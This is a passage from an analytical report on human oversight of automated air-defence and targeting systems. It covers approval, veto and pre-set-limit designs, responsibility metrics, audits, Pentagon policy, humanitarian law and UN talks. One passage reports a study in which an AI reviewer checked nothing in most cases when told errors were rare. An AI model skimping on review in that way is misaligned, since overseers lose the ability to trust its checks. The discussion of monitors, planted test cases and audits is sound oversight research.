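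Hawley gives one total, for the 2003 war: Patriot engaged 11 targets it had identified as missiles, and two of those engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Even if the 11 engagements were independent and each had the same chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 52%. The total also excludes friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked but did not attack.

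Successful defences are even harder to count. When an automatic gun stops a missile, the only record may be a short classified report, rather than the inquiry that follows the shooting down of an airliner. Researchers would also need to know how often a person prevented a mistaken launch, and how often waiting for a person let an attack succeed. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired at the aircraft. The Navy then stressed that captains did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting, and the crew of the Vincennes had the Stark in mind a year later. A list of mistaken launches would include the Vincennes' shooting down of an airliner but not the attack on the Stark.

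Commanders tend to use automatic modes when they expect fast missiles and require approval when civil or friendly aircraft are nearby, so a difference in accident rates between the two routes might come from the surroundings and the type of attack. A fairer test would give trained crews and automatic rules the same recorded tracks, including those from the Vincennes, mixed with tracks of real attacks and ordinary flights. It could count both mistaken launches and missed missiles, although it could not reproduce the fear of being hit.

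None of the five published accounts describes an operator who saw a calibrated probability of hostility, or a weapon that fired in response to one. The accidents show how false tracks, wrong labels and missing data can lead to a launch on either route, but not whether an officer who saw "30% hostile" on a display would do better than a launcher that received the same figure.

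## Approval, veto and limits set in advance

Designers have several options between a person who decides every case and a weapon that nobody supervises. The software can wait for an operator's approval, give the operator a fixed time to stop an action, act alone within limits that people set in advance, or switch between these arrangements as conditions change.

To see the differences, suppose a ship's officer has 30 seconds to decide about a single object, as in the earlier 80-second example. The software gives the object an 85% probability of being hostile. This exceeds the action threshold of 80%, so the software selects a launch.

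### The same object under four designs

| Design | Officer says nothing | Officer is overloaded | Officer is wrong | Launcher loses contact with the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No launch | Objects the officer does not reach go unopposed | A mistaken "yes" launches at a harmless aircraft; a mistaken "no" lets an attacker through | No launch |
| Veto within 30 seconds | Launch when the time runs out | The system launches at every object the officer does not reach | The same two mistakes, but a wrong launch needs no action from the officer | Launch, with no way to stop it |
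| Pre-set limits | Launch if the object is inside the limits | No effect on objects inside the limits | A mistake in the limits affects every object that fits them | Automatic action continues until the limits expire |
| Switching | Depends on the mode; the software may treat silence as overload and take over | The system takes over some or all decisions | The officer may be mistaken about who is in control | The launcher goes to whatever mode the designers chose for this case |

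Approval and veto lead to different results only when the officer doesn't answer in time. Near a busy air route, a navy might count a false launch as a loss of 4 and a miss as a loss of 1, which gives the threshold of 80%. If the probability of a threat is 85% and the officer doesn't answer, the expected loss is 0.85 under approval, because the system doesn't launch (0.85 × 1), and 0.60 under a veto, because it does (0.15 × 4). On the open sea, where the navy might reverse the two losses, the figures are 3.4 and 0.15.

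The operator's silence leads to a lower expected loss under the veto in both places because the software selects a launch only above the action threshold, where launching has the lower expected loss by definition. A navy that fully trusts its probabilities and loss figures therefore has no reason, based on expected loss, to let silence stop a launch. The case for approval depends on doubting those numbers, or on a legal or moral requirement that a person decide. The doubt need not be large. If only 70% of the objects given an 85% probability of being hostile really are, the expected loss from silence near the air route is 0.70 under approval and 1.20 under the veto.

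If an overloaded officer doesn't get to an object in time, the effect is the same as if the officer had stayed silent. If three such objects arrive together and the officer needs 15 seconds for each, the third gets no decision. Under approval the ship doesn't fire at it, and under the veto the ship fires without anyone having looked at it.

With pre-set limits, the ship might be allowed to fire automatically for the next two hours, only towards the north-west, and only at objects below 100 metres that fly faster than 500 knots. The height limit excludes an airliner at cruising height. If nobody renews the time limit, the ship goes back to waiting for approval, so even a launcher that has lost its link can act alone for two hours at most.

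*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI in software security, includes a rule for choosing between these designs in its table of conditions for effective review. If a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the action should be governed by limits set in advance instead of waiting for approval. By that rule, an officer who needs 15 seconds can approve launches against one or two of the objects, but not three.

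### Switching with the operator's load

A switching design is meant to use the officer's judgment when there is time and automatic action when there is not. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes a test in which 24 people supervised a simulated swarm of drones searching for vehicles. Software estimated their mental workload from physiological and behavioural data. At high load, it drew their attention to unread messages and to areas without drones. At the highest level, overload, it also made and carried out some decisions itself, such as sending drones to an area that had none.

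When software took over search tasks but not the decision to fire, participants detected a larger share of the vehicles, handled messages better and spent less time under high load than in an earlier experiment without this help. But they did not neutralise significantly more vehicles, and their time in overload did not change significantly. Rauffet points out that people who find more vehicles also create more work for themselves. The comparison is between two separate experiments, so it is weaker than one within a single trial.

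Rauffet also warns that people can lose track of which mode a system is in when control passes back and forth, as Patriot's tactical director apparently did in 2003. Switching modes according to workload makes this more likely, because the mode can change without anyone ordering it. If an officer's workload hovers around the trigger level, control could change hands several times within 30 seconds. Designers can reduce such switching by having the system take control at a higher workload than the one at which it gives control back, and by blocking any switch during an engagement. An opponent might still send cheap decoys to overload the officer and push the ship into automatic mode.

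### The ResQu model

An officer can approve every launch and still have almost no influence on what the ship fires at. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure that influence on a scale from 0 to 1. They call it causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome, and distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties that an organisation assigns to the person.

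The measure comes from information theory and uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome Z with several possible values z, the entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) × log₂ p(z)

If a ship fires at half of all objects, the entropy of "fire or hold" is 1 bit. If it fires at 10% of them, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it always does the same thing, the entropy is 0. The general formula for the person's responsibility is

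Resp(Z) = H(Z given everything the system measured, inferred and selected) ÷ H(Z)

The top of the fraction is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know everything the system did. The model assumes no other source of randomness, so this remainder must come from the person. For a weapon that classifies each object as "target" or "not a target" and leaves the final choice to an operator, the formula becomes

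Resp = H(X given Y) ÷ H(X)

where Y is the system's classification and X is the operator's choice. If the operator always follows the classification, X is fully predictable from Y and the result is 0. If the classification gives no clue to the operator's choice, the result is 1.

Four inputs determine the answer for a weapon of this kind:

- the share of objects that are real targets, P
- the operator's detection sensitivity
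- the system's detection sensitivity
- the losses from a false action and from a miss

Detection sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average readings for targets and for harmless objects, measured in standard deviations. An observer with a neutral threshold classifies 69% of objects correctly at a d′ of 1 and 87% at a d′ of 2.3.

The losses and the share of targets set the evidence a rational observer needs before acting. The likelihood ratio has to exceed

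β = [(1 − P) ÷ P] × [C_false ÷ C_miss]

This is the action threshold from Bayes' rule in another form. Once the operator has seen the system's classification, P becomes the posterior probability, so the operator should use one value of β after "target" and another after "not a target".

The calculation also ignores time and assumes that the operator and the system use different evidence and make independent errors, that the operator knows how reliable the system is and acts rationally, and that conditions stay stable.

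### An example with a strong system and a weak observer

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives all the inputs for a simple case. A worker inspects factory items, 40% of which are defective, and a system shows a red light for "defective" or a green light for "sound". The worker has a d′ of 1 and the system a d′ of 2.3. A correct choice earns one point, rejecting a sound item loses one, and accepting a defective item loses two. Rejecting a sound item is therefore two points worse than accepting it, and accepting a defective item is three points worse than rejecting it. Without the lights, β is (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (2 ÷ 3) = 1.

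The system shows red for 87% of defective items and 13% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, an item with a red light has an 82% chance of being defective, and one with a green light has a 9% chance. With these probabilities, the formula for β gives about 1/7 after red and 7 after green. A rational worker should thus overrule either light only when their own evidence points the other way by more than 7 to 1, which seldom happens with a d′ of 1.

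For 1,000 items, the result looks like this:

| Light | Worker rejects | Worker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 417 | 8 |
| Green | 8 | 567 |

The worker rejects about 42% of items, which gives an H(X) of 0.983 bits. They accept 1.9% of items after a red light, which leaves 0.136 bits of uncertainty, and reject 1.3% after a green light, which leaves 0.101 bits. Weighting these by how often each light appears gives 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.101, or about 0.116 bits. The worker's responsibility is 0.116 ÷ 0.983, or 12%.

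The practical effect is even smaller than one would expect from the 12% figure. In 1,000 items, the worker overrules the system about 16 times, and only about 60% of those decisions are right. The system alone makes 125 errors, and the two together make 122. The score rises from 700 points to 707. If the items were radar contacts and a rejection meant a launch, an officer with these abilities could have the final say on every launch, use all the information perfectly and still make hardly any difference.

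Douer and Meyer calculated the same measure for many combinations of system and operator sensitivity, with targets making up 20% of the objects. The operator's responsibility is below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and close to 0 when it is more than triple. When the two sensitivities are equal, responsibility is between 40% and 60% if both are good. It is between 60% and 80% if both are poor, because a poor system gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

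### Approval and veto in the model

Both designs use the same formula. The model assumes that the operator always chooses in time and that this choice always determines the outcome. Under these assumptions, the flow of information and the responsibility are the same in both designs. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the designs is not always as great as people think.

Missed deadlines change this. If an operator copies the classification whenever they answer but misses half of the deadlines at random, the veto design gives a responsibility of 0 with the system above, because the ship always does what the system selected. Under approval, the ship fires at about half of the flagged objects, and the formula gives 57%. The operator adds no judgment in either case, but under approval their missed deadlines make the outcome less predictable from the classification, and the formula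 counts that as a human contribution.

A high value therefore shows that the operator had influence, but not that the operator used good judgment. An operator who ignored the system and tossed a coin would get 100%. A low value does not prove that a person is useless either, because the measure is an average over many cases. An officer who follows a good system for a year, then overrides it once and saves an airliner, will still have a value close to 0. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds measures for a single past event, which suit accident investigations better.

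Douer and Meyer argue from their results that demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. They expect future weapons to outperform people at telling combatants from civilians, and fear that operators will then be blamed for outcomes they barely influenced. The mathematics supports the claim that a person adds little if the system detects far better than the person and conditions stay the same, but whether a particular weapon meets that condition has to be tested. A calculation with fixed inputs also leaves out sudden drops in the system's d′, for example when an opponent changes tactics.

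### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with what people did and felt in the inspection task. Participants judged items by the length of a rectangle on a screen, and the researchers controlled the participants' sensitivity (d′) by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. In the first experiment, half of the 60 students had a d′ of 1 and half had a d′ of 2.3. Each student worked with both a weak and a strong system for 100 items, and afterwards rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

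A second experiment set the sensitivity (d′) of 30 students at 1 and gave them two strong systems. One system used the same threshold as a rational participant, while the other's threshold was so much lower that it caught almost every defect but also flagged 65% of the sound items.

| Participant and system | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak participant, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
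| Weak participant, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong participant, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong participant, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: weak participant, strong system, same threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: weak participant, strong system, much lower threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predictions put the groups in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages. But in both experiments, weak participants with a strong system contributed far more than they should have. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by following the system's lights.

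The last row of the table shows that a rational operator relies much less on a system when its designers set a threshold the operator disagrees with, even if the system detects far better than the operator does. A weapon that raises an alarm on weak evidence therefore gives the officer a larger role, but much of that role is correcting a threshold that somebody could have changed beforehand.

Felt and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 across the six groups. However, the participants' opinion of the system explained more of how responsible they felt than their measured contribution did. They also judged another person in the same position to be about as responsible as themselves. An officer who trusts a system may therefore feel less responsible for its mistakes, regardless of the rules.

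The correlations come from only six averages. Most participants were engineering students who learned after every item whether they had been right, feedback that weapon crews rarely get. The experiments also set no short deadline, so they cannot show how approval and veto differ under time pressure.

### A framework for automation risk

ResQu measures the person's share of the outcome but not the harm. In February 2026, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, proposed a formula for the expected loss per decision:

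expected loss = P(F) × P(H given F and A) × E(S given H)

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is its severity and A is the level of automation. The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm. Under the paper's assumptions, it equals the chance that the system carries out the wrong output before anyone stops it. So a navy could reduce the risk by making the software more accurate or its mistakes easier to stop.

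To find A, they score three features from 0 to 1 and take the highest:

A = max(decision authority, difficulty of override, slowness of failure detection)

Decision authority scores 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides. A equals the highest score, which marks the weakest safeguard. If an officer approves each launch (0.5) and would probably notice a mistake quickly (0.2), but can hardly ever stop a missile in flight (0.9), then A is 0.9. A better display might lower the score for detection to 0.1, but A would stay at 0.9. This is a useful warning against relying on approval alone. However, a veto design presumably scores 1 because the system decides, so its A is the same as that of a weapon nobody can stop.

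Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with 1,000 credit applications a month, a failure rate of 3% and a loss of $50,000 for each harmful failure. The expected loss is $1.275 million a month if 85% of failures get through, and $225,000 if human review lets only 15% through. They assumed all of the inputs. They also assign A = 0.1 to the version with human review, although their own scale gives at least 0.5 to a system in which a person approves. The framework has no formula for turning A into a probability of harm.

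Nobody has yet tested the framework on data, and the two researchers leave this to future work. They call for data on more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and for figures on how many systems were in use. They also discuss Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software error. They work backwards from that loss to a 98% chance of failure, but a single event cannot establish such a probability.

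The formula assumes that harm occurs only when the system carries out a wrong output, which is a further problem in air defence. If the software correctly identifies a missile but the officer approves the interceptor launch too late, the expected loss in the formula is zero, even though the missile may sink the ship. A navy could add such losses to the cost of oversight, which the framework includes separately, but it would have to estimate them itself.

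### Routing by confidence

A system can also switch routes according to its confidence in each case, handling the clear ones itself and sending the uncertain ones to a person. If 800 of 1,000 objects are clear, the person examines only 200 and can spend five times as long on each.

How much work this saves depends on how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Overall accuracy is thus a poor guide to how many reviewers a system needs.

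The danger is undetected errors in the 800 cases that nobody reviews. There are 16 if the system is right in 98% of these cases, but 48 if it is overconfident and right in only 94%. The reviewers' work on the other 200 cases looks the same either way, so they could do it very well and never discover the overconfidence. The school in Minab might well have been among the 800, since confidence in its military status reportedly stayed high throughout the review.

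*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on both the reviewers' competence and which outputs reach them. Its experiment covers one model and one task. The scores used to route outputs were not validated measures of confidence, and the study did not examine what reviewers decided.

Sending the most uncertain cases to a person can also waste their time. With an action threshold of 80%, an object with a 50% probability of being hostile is very uncertain, but the decision to hold fire is fairly clear. At 79%, one more piece of evidence could change the decision. Choosing cases by how close they are to the threshold and how much harm a mistake would cause makes more sense, although the person would still not see errors the system made with high confidence.

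### Checks that expose hidden errors

**Random audits** are the most direct remedy. Someone picks cases at random, including those with confident assessments, and establishes the truth from separate evidence. In the example with 48 hidden errors, a random sample of 100 of the 800 clear cases would contain about six errors on average, and two or fewer only about one time in 20. A fairly small audit can therefore expose a serious calibration problem. Finding rare errors takes far larger samples. If one case in 100 is wrong, an audit of 50 cases will find no errors about 60% of the time.

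The evidence for audits in this role comes mainly from simulation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) modelled the review of payments in the American food assistance programme. Reviewing cases flagged by AI and also putting unflagged cases through ordinary review depended less on the AI's ability to detect errors than reviewing flagged cases alone. But flagged cases got no second review under the combined approach, so it did more damage when a reviewer failed to correct one than when a flag was missing.

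**Inserted test cases** measure how well reviewers catch errors. The organisation adds recommendations it knows are false and counts how many of them the reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for firms that use AI agents in their own research, and would measure the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. It found that nobody had yet run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Laboratory experiments have used the same principle for decades, giving deliberately unreliable aids to participants who were mostly students.

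*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer by planting wrong figures in financial drafts and telling the reviewer how common errors were. When the stated error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four cases. It caught about a third of the planted errors with a single look-up and all of them with nine. The result matters for any army that wants a second AI system to check the first, though it does not apply directly to people.

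Test cases inserted into a weapons system must not be able to cause a real launch, and crews must not start to assume that every strange object is a test. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If an officer catches 16 of 20 inserted errors, the officer's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%.

**Logs** show what people did in real cases, though they contain only the errors that somebody eventually noticed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI assisted the review, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found before or after the output was used. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* would also divide the delay into the time until a flag appears, until someone reviews it, and until someone fixes the problem. This would show whether a sudden rise in flags has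 overwhelmed the reviewers. The best evidence for logs in air defence is the Vincennes inquiry, which used the ship's recordings to correct the crew's memories.

**Override rates** are easy to collect but can be misread. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate as not reviewing its output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends also examining individual cases.

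The inspection example shows how misleading the raw override rate can be. The system was wrong in 12.5% of cases, but a perfectly rational worker overruled it in only 1.6%, because the worker could not see most of its errors. Over 100 items, this worker would have about a one-in-five chance of never overruling the system. About 60% of the overrides were justified, but they corrected only about 7% of the system's errors. An organisation that sees the 7% figure knows to give the worker better evidence before asking them to try harder.

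## Rules on human judgment and responsibility

An army can measure how often its operators overrule a machine, but no law or official policy requires a particular rate. American policy depends mainly on whether a person or the machine selects the target, but the law of armed conflict applies to every attack, however the attacker chose the target.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under this policy, the people who command or operate an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive uses these definitions:

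- An **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** does the same, but lets operators step in and stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

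Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank objects and choose when to fire, as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. An approval design is therefore semi-autonomous, but a veto design is autonomous because it can attack when the operator does nothing.

The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every situation. They argued that human judgment requires involvement in the wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. On this reading, an officer who sets rules in port can exercise appropriate judgment over a launch weeks later.

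Some autonomous weapons need the approval of senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review requirement when there is an urgent military need.

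The table applies the directive to the designs in earlier sections. The classifications follow from its definitions and are not official rulings.

| Design | Likely status | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Software that automatically points an unarmed camera | Outside the directive | No |
| Separate software that recommends targets to a person | Probably outside the directive | No |
| Launcher that waits for an operator to approve each target | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
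| Ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles under supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt, as local defence |
| Automatic jammer used against equipment | Autonomous | Exempt, if the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles it selects | Autonomous | Required |

The exemption for local defence covers supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The targets must be equipment rather than people, although an aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. Most of the automatic air defences described earlier therefore need no senior review. Patriot would usually qualify when it guards a base, even though its automatic mode contributed to the death of an American pilot in 2003.

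Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements. They need realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. They must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for further input. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and give clear feedback on the state of the system. The crew of the Gettysburg lacked such feedback and did not know that their "friend or foe" equipment was broken.

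### Software that only advises

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program that calculates probabilities or recommends targets but cannot send a command to a weapon therefore seems to fall outside it. If the same program is part of a missile system's fire control, the directive covers it, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes identifying targets and bringing them to the operator's attention.

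The boundary is less clear for a program such as Maven. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services. Targeting software could arguably count as related equipment, but Maven supports many weapons and also handles tasks unrelated to any of them, so treating it as part of each weapon system would stretch the definition.

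This legal boundary can put more scrutiny on the less dangerous system. If a program recommends 1,000 buildings as targets and a person approves each in 20 seconds, the program may need no review under the directive, while a drone that selects a single vehicle in an empty desert needs two reviews. The drone needs them because nobody confirms its target, but the program could do far more harm if the person's confirmation is nominal.

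Other rules do apply to advisory software. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, which include traceable methods and the ability to switch a system off. These principles are much more general than the directive and have no comparable approval procedure.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the joint force chooses targets. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

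An AI that initiates actions while a person monitors it is a veto design if that person can stop the action. Using this design for targeting would be a major change. The doctrine's argument from speed is weak for buildings but stronger for mobile launchers, which may move before several people have reviewed the target.

The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. Other passages warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

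NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a Pentagon official, asked about the revision, replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is compatible with the doctrine because the official described present practice. It also leaves the Pentagon free to decide which decisions count as critical. Ranking a school among the first day's recommended targets might not count, even if the ranking strongly affects what the commander later approves.

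### The overdue policy on autonomy

A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to The Straits Times. That period ended in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have changed the policy without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

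The update could keep the present standard and speed up the reviews, or it could change the standard. If the new directive defined selection more narrowly, for instance, some weapons that now need senior approval could be reclassified as semi-autonomous without any change to their software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

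The Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command is to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists for the coming weeks concern its commander, careers in robotics and powers to buy equipment, but not human judgment over the use of force.

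### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could put its own standard into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific requirements:

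- Operators must be able to supervise the system, and to intervene or end its operation.
- A fail-safe must allow manual control.
- The people in control must receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The last two would supply some of the missing evidence on how well human checks work. A record of near misses would show some of the mistaken launches that someone stopped, but it would omit mistakes that nobody noticed.

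The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and forbid the use of these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include a separate bill's proposal to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to use them as much as possible. The draft would have the Pentagon's testing office check that the weapons work against adaptive opponents, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

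These rules had not become law by early December 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House of Representatives passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. An attempt to bring the Senate version to the floor failed on 14 July, and the Senate had not taken it up again by mid-November. Staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, and Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the talks in early December as in their final stretch.

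Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee. He co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's AI rules are largely based. The rules could therefore return next year even if the compromise leaves them out.

### What the law asks of a commander with a probability

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies regardless of what these policies require. Its rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party to the protocol, while the United States is not but accepts the basic duties as binding customary law.

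Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. The protocol requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and has a similar presumption for places such as schools and homes. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

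None of these rules sets a numerical threshold. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A displayed 90% probability that a target is valid is part of that information, but its weight depends on whether the commander has reason to believe it. If nobody has checked the system's calibration, or the underlying image is seven years old, the 90% figure may be a poor basis for an attack.

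Because commanders have a duty to verify targets, the checks available to them matter as much as the probability. Suppose 1,000 buildings each have a 90% probability of being military, so that about 100 are civilian. A recent satellite image would show signs of civilian use at 70% of the civilian buildings and 2% of the military ones. Checking the images would flag 88 buildings, 70 civilian and 18 military, and the other 912 would each have a 97% probability of being military. A commander who could have had the images within minutes but attacked at 90% may have broken the duty of precaution, while one with no feasible way to check is in a better legal position.

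The principle of distinction also limits the action threshold. With a loss of 1 for a false action and 4 for a miss, minimizing expected loss gives a threshold of 20%, so the software would fire at an object with a 30% chance of being hostile. If the alternative is an airliner, the object is probably civilian, and firing at it is very hard to reconcile with the rule on doubt, however bad the consequences of a miss. A designer could add a separate minimum probability for firing that applies regardless of the losses, but the law doesn't specify what it should be.

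Less harmful responses face fewer legal limits. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, so launching a decoy or turning a camera is not an attack. Most jamming isn't either, though jamming an airliner's navigation could endanger it. At 30%, the ship could therefore use a decoy, call the aircraft by radio and wait for a better identification before firing.

Judging proportionality requires more than the probability that the target was correctly identified. Suppose the target is certainly military, but there is a 5% chance that 100 civilians are sheltering in its basement. The expected harm is five deaths, the same as if five civilians were certainly there. A commander who sees only that figure cannot tell that checking the basement might show whether civilians are there. Even with all the figures, someone has to judge whether the harm is excessive, and the software has no neutral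 scale for comparing civilian lives with military advantage.

### Applying the law before the target appears

On the external route, the commander has to make these judgments about objects that have not yet appeared on radar. The pre-set rules must allow only attacks that would be lawful in the circumstances the commander can reasonably expect. A short time limit makes this much easier. If a civil aircraft that meets all the conditions for firing passes once every 200 hours on average, the chance of meeting one is about 1% during a two-hour authorisation and 57% during a week-long one.

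The duty to cancel an attack continues after activation, but it has little practical effect if the crew cannot reach the launcher or recognise the error in time. Software can do part of the task, as the Seasparrow program did by cancelling an engagement when the target's identity changed to "friend". People still have to decide beforehand which new information should lead to a cancellation, and a civil aircraft whose transponder fails may never provide that information.

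Passing probabilities to an operator allows more time for case-by-case judgment than passing them directly to a control unit, but this helps only if the operator uses that time. An officer who approves a launch without being able to examine the target has followed the procedure but may not have met the legal duty. The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike asked whether the United States had done everything feasible to verify the target, and the number of people who had approved the strike did not change its answer.

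### The Red Cross on decision support

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting humanitarian law, treats advisory software and autonomous weapons differently. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* combines a report the ICRC commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own observations. It accepts that decision support systems can help commanders, who must assess information from all available sources, but it warns that people may let a system's output replace a legal judgment that only they can make.

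The ICRC gives the example of software that provides an assessment, with 85% confidence, that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends a course of action, attacking it with artillery. It urges particular caution about tools that recommend actions or make predictions, because one recommendation may combine several steps that people used to check separately. The user can then do little more than accept or reject the whole result.

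The ICRC considers a single system's output unlikely to be enough for deciding whether a target is lawful. Users should be able to understand the output, challenge it and compare it with another source, and they need enough time to do so. The ICRC notes that armies have recognised deliberately slowing down as a way to reduce civilian casualties. For Minab, the comparison would have required a source independent of the old database entry.

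These recommendations fit planned strikes better than missile defence. A ship's officer with five seconds to decide cannot consult another source, and following the ICRC's advice to preserve time for deliberation would leave many missiles unopposed. The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons addresses this by limiting what a weapon may do by itself. The ICRC wants a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects and on those that target people directly.

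Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed limits on the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons. It would also restrict their use to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and require human supervision with a real chance to intervene. A ship that fires automatically only at missiles, for two hours and in one direction on the open sea, might meet most of these limits, but it would not if it were near a busy air route.

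### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so each has a veto. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents.

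A conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 had to decide what would follow. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. An early proposal would have started negotiations on a binding protocol. Around two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions, because Russia had reportedly objected to both. Løvold supports a treaty, and much of his account comes from closed meetings, but the outcome he describes matches other reports.

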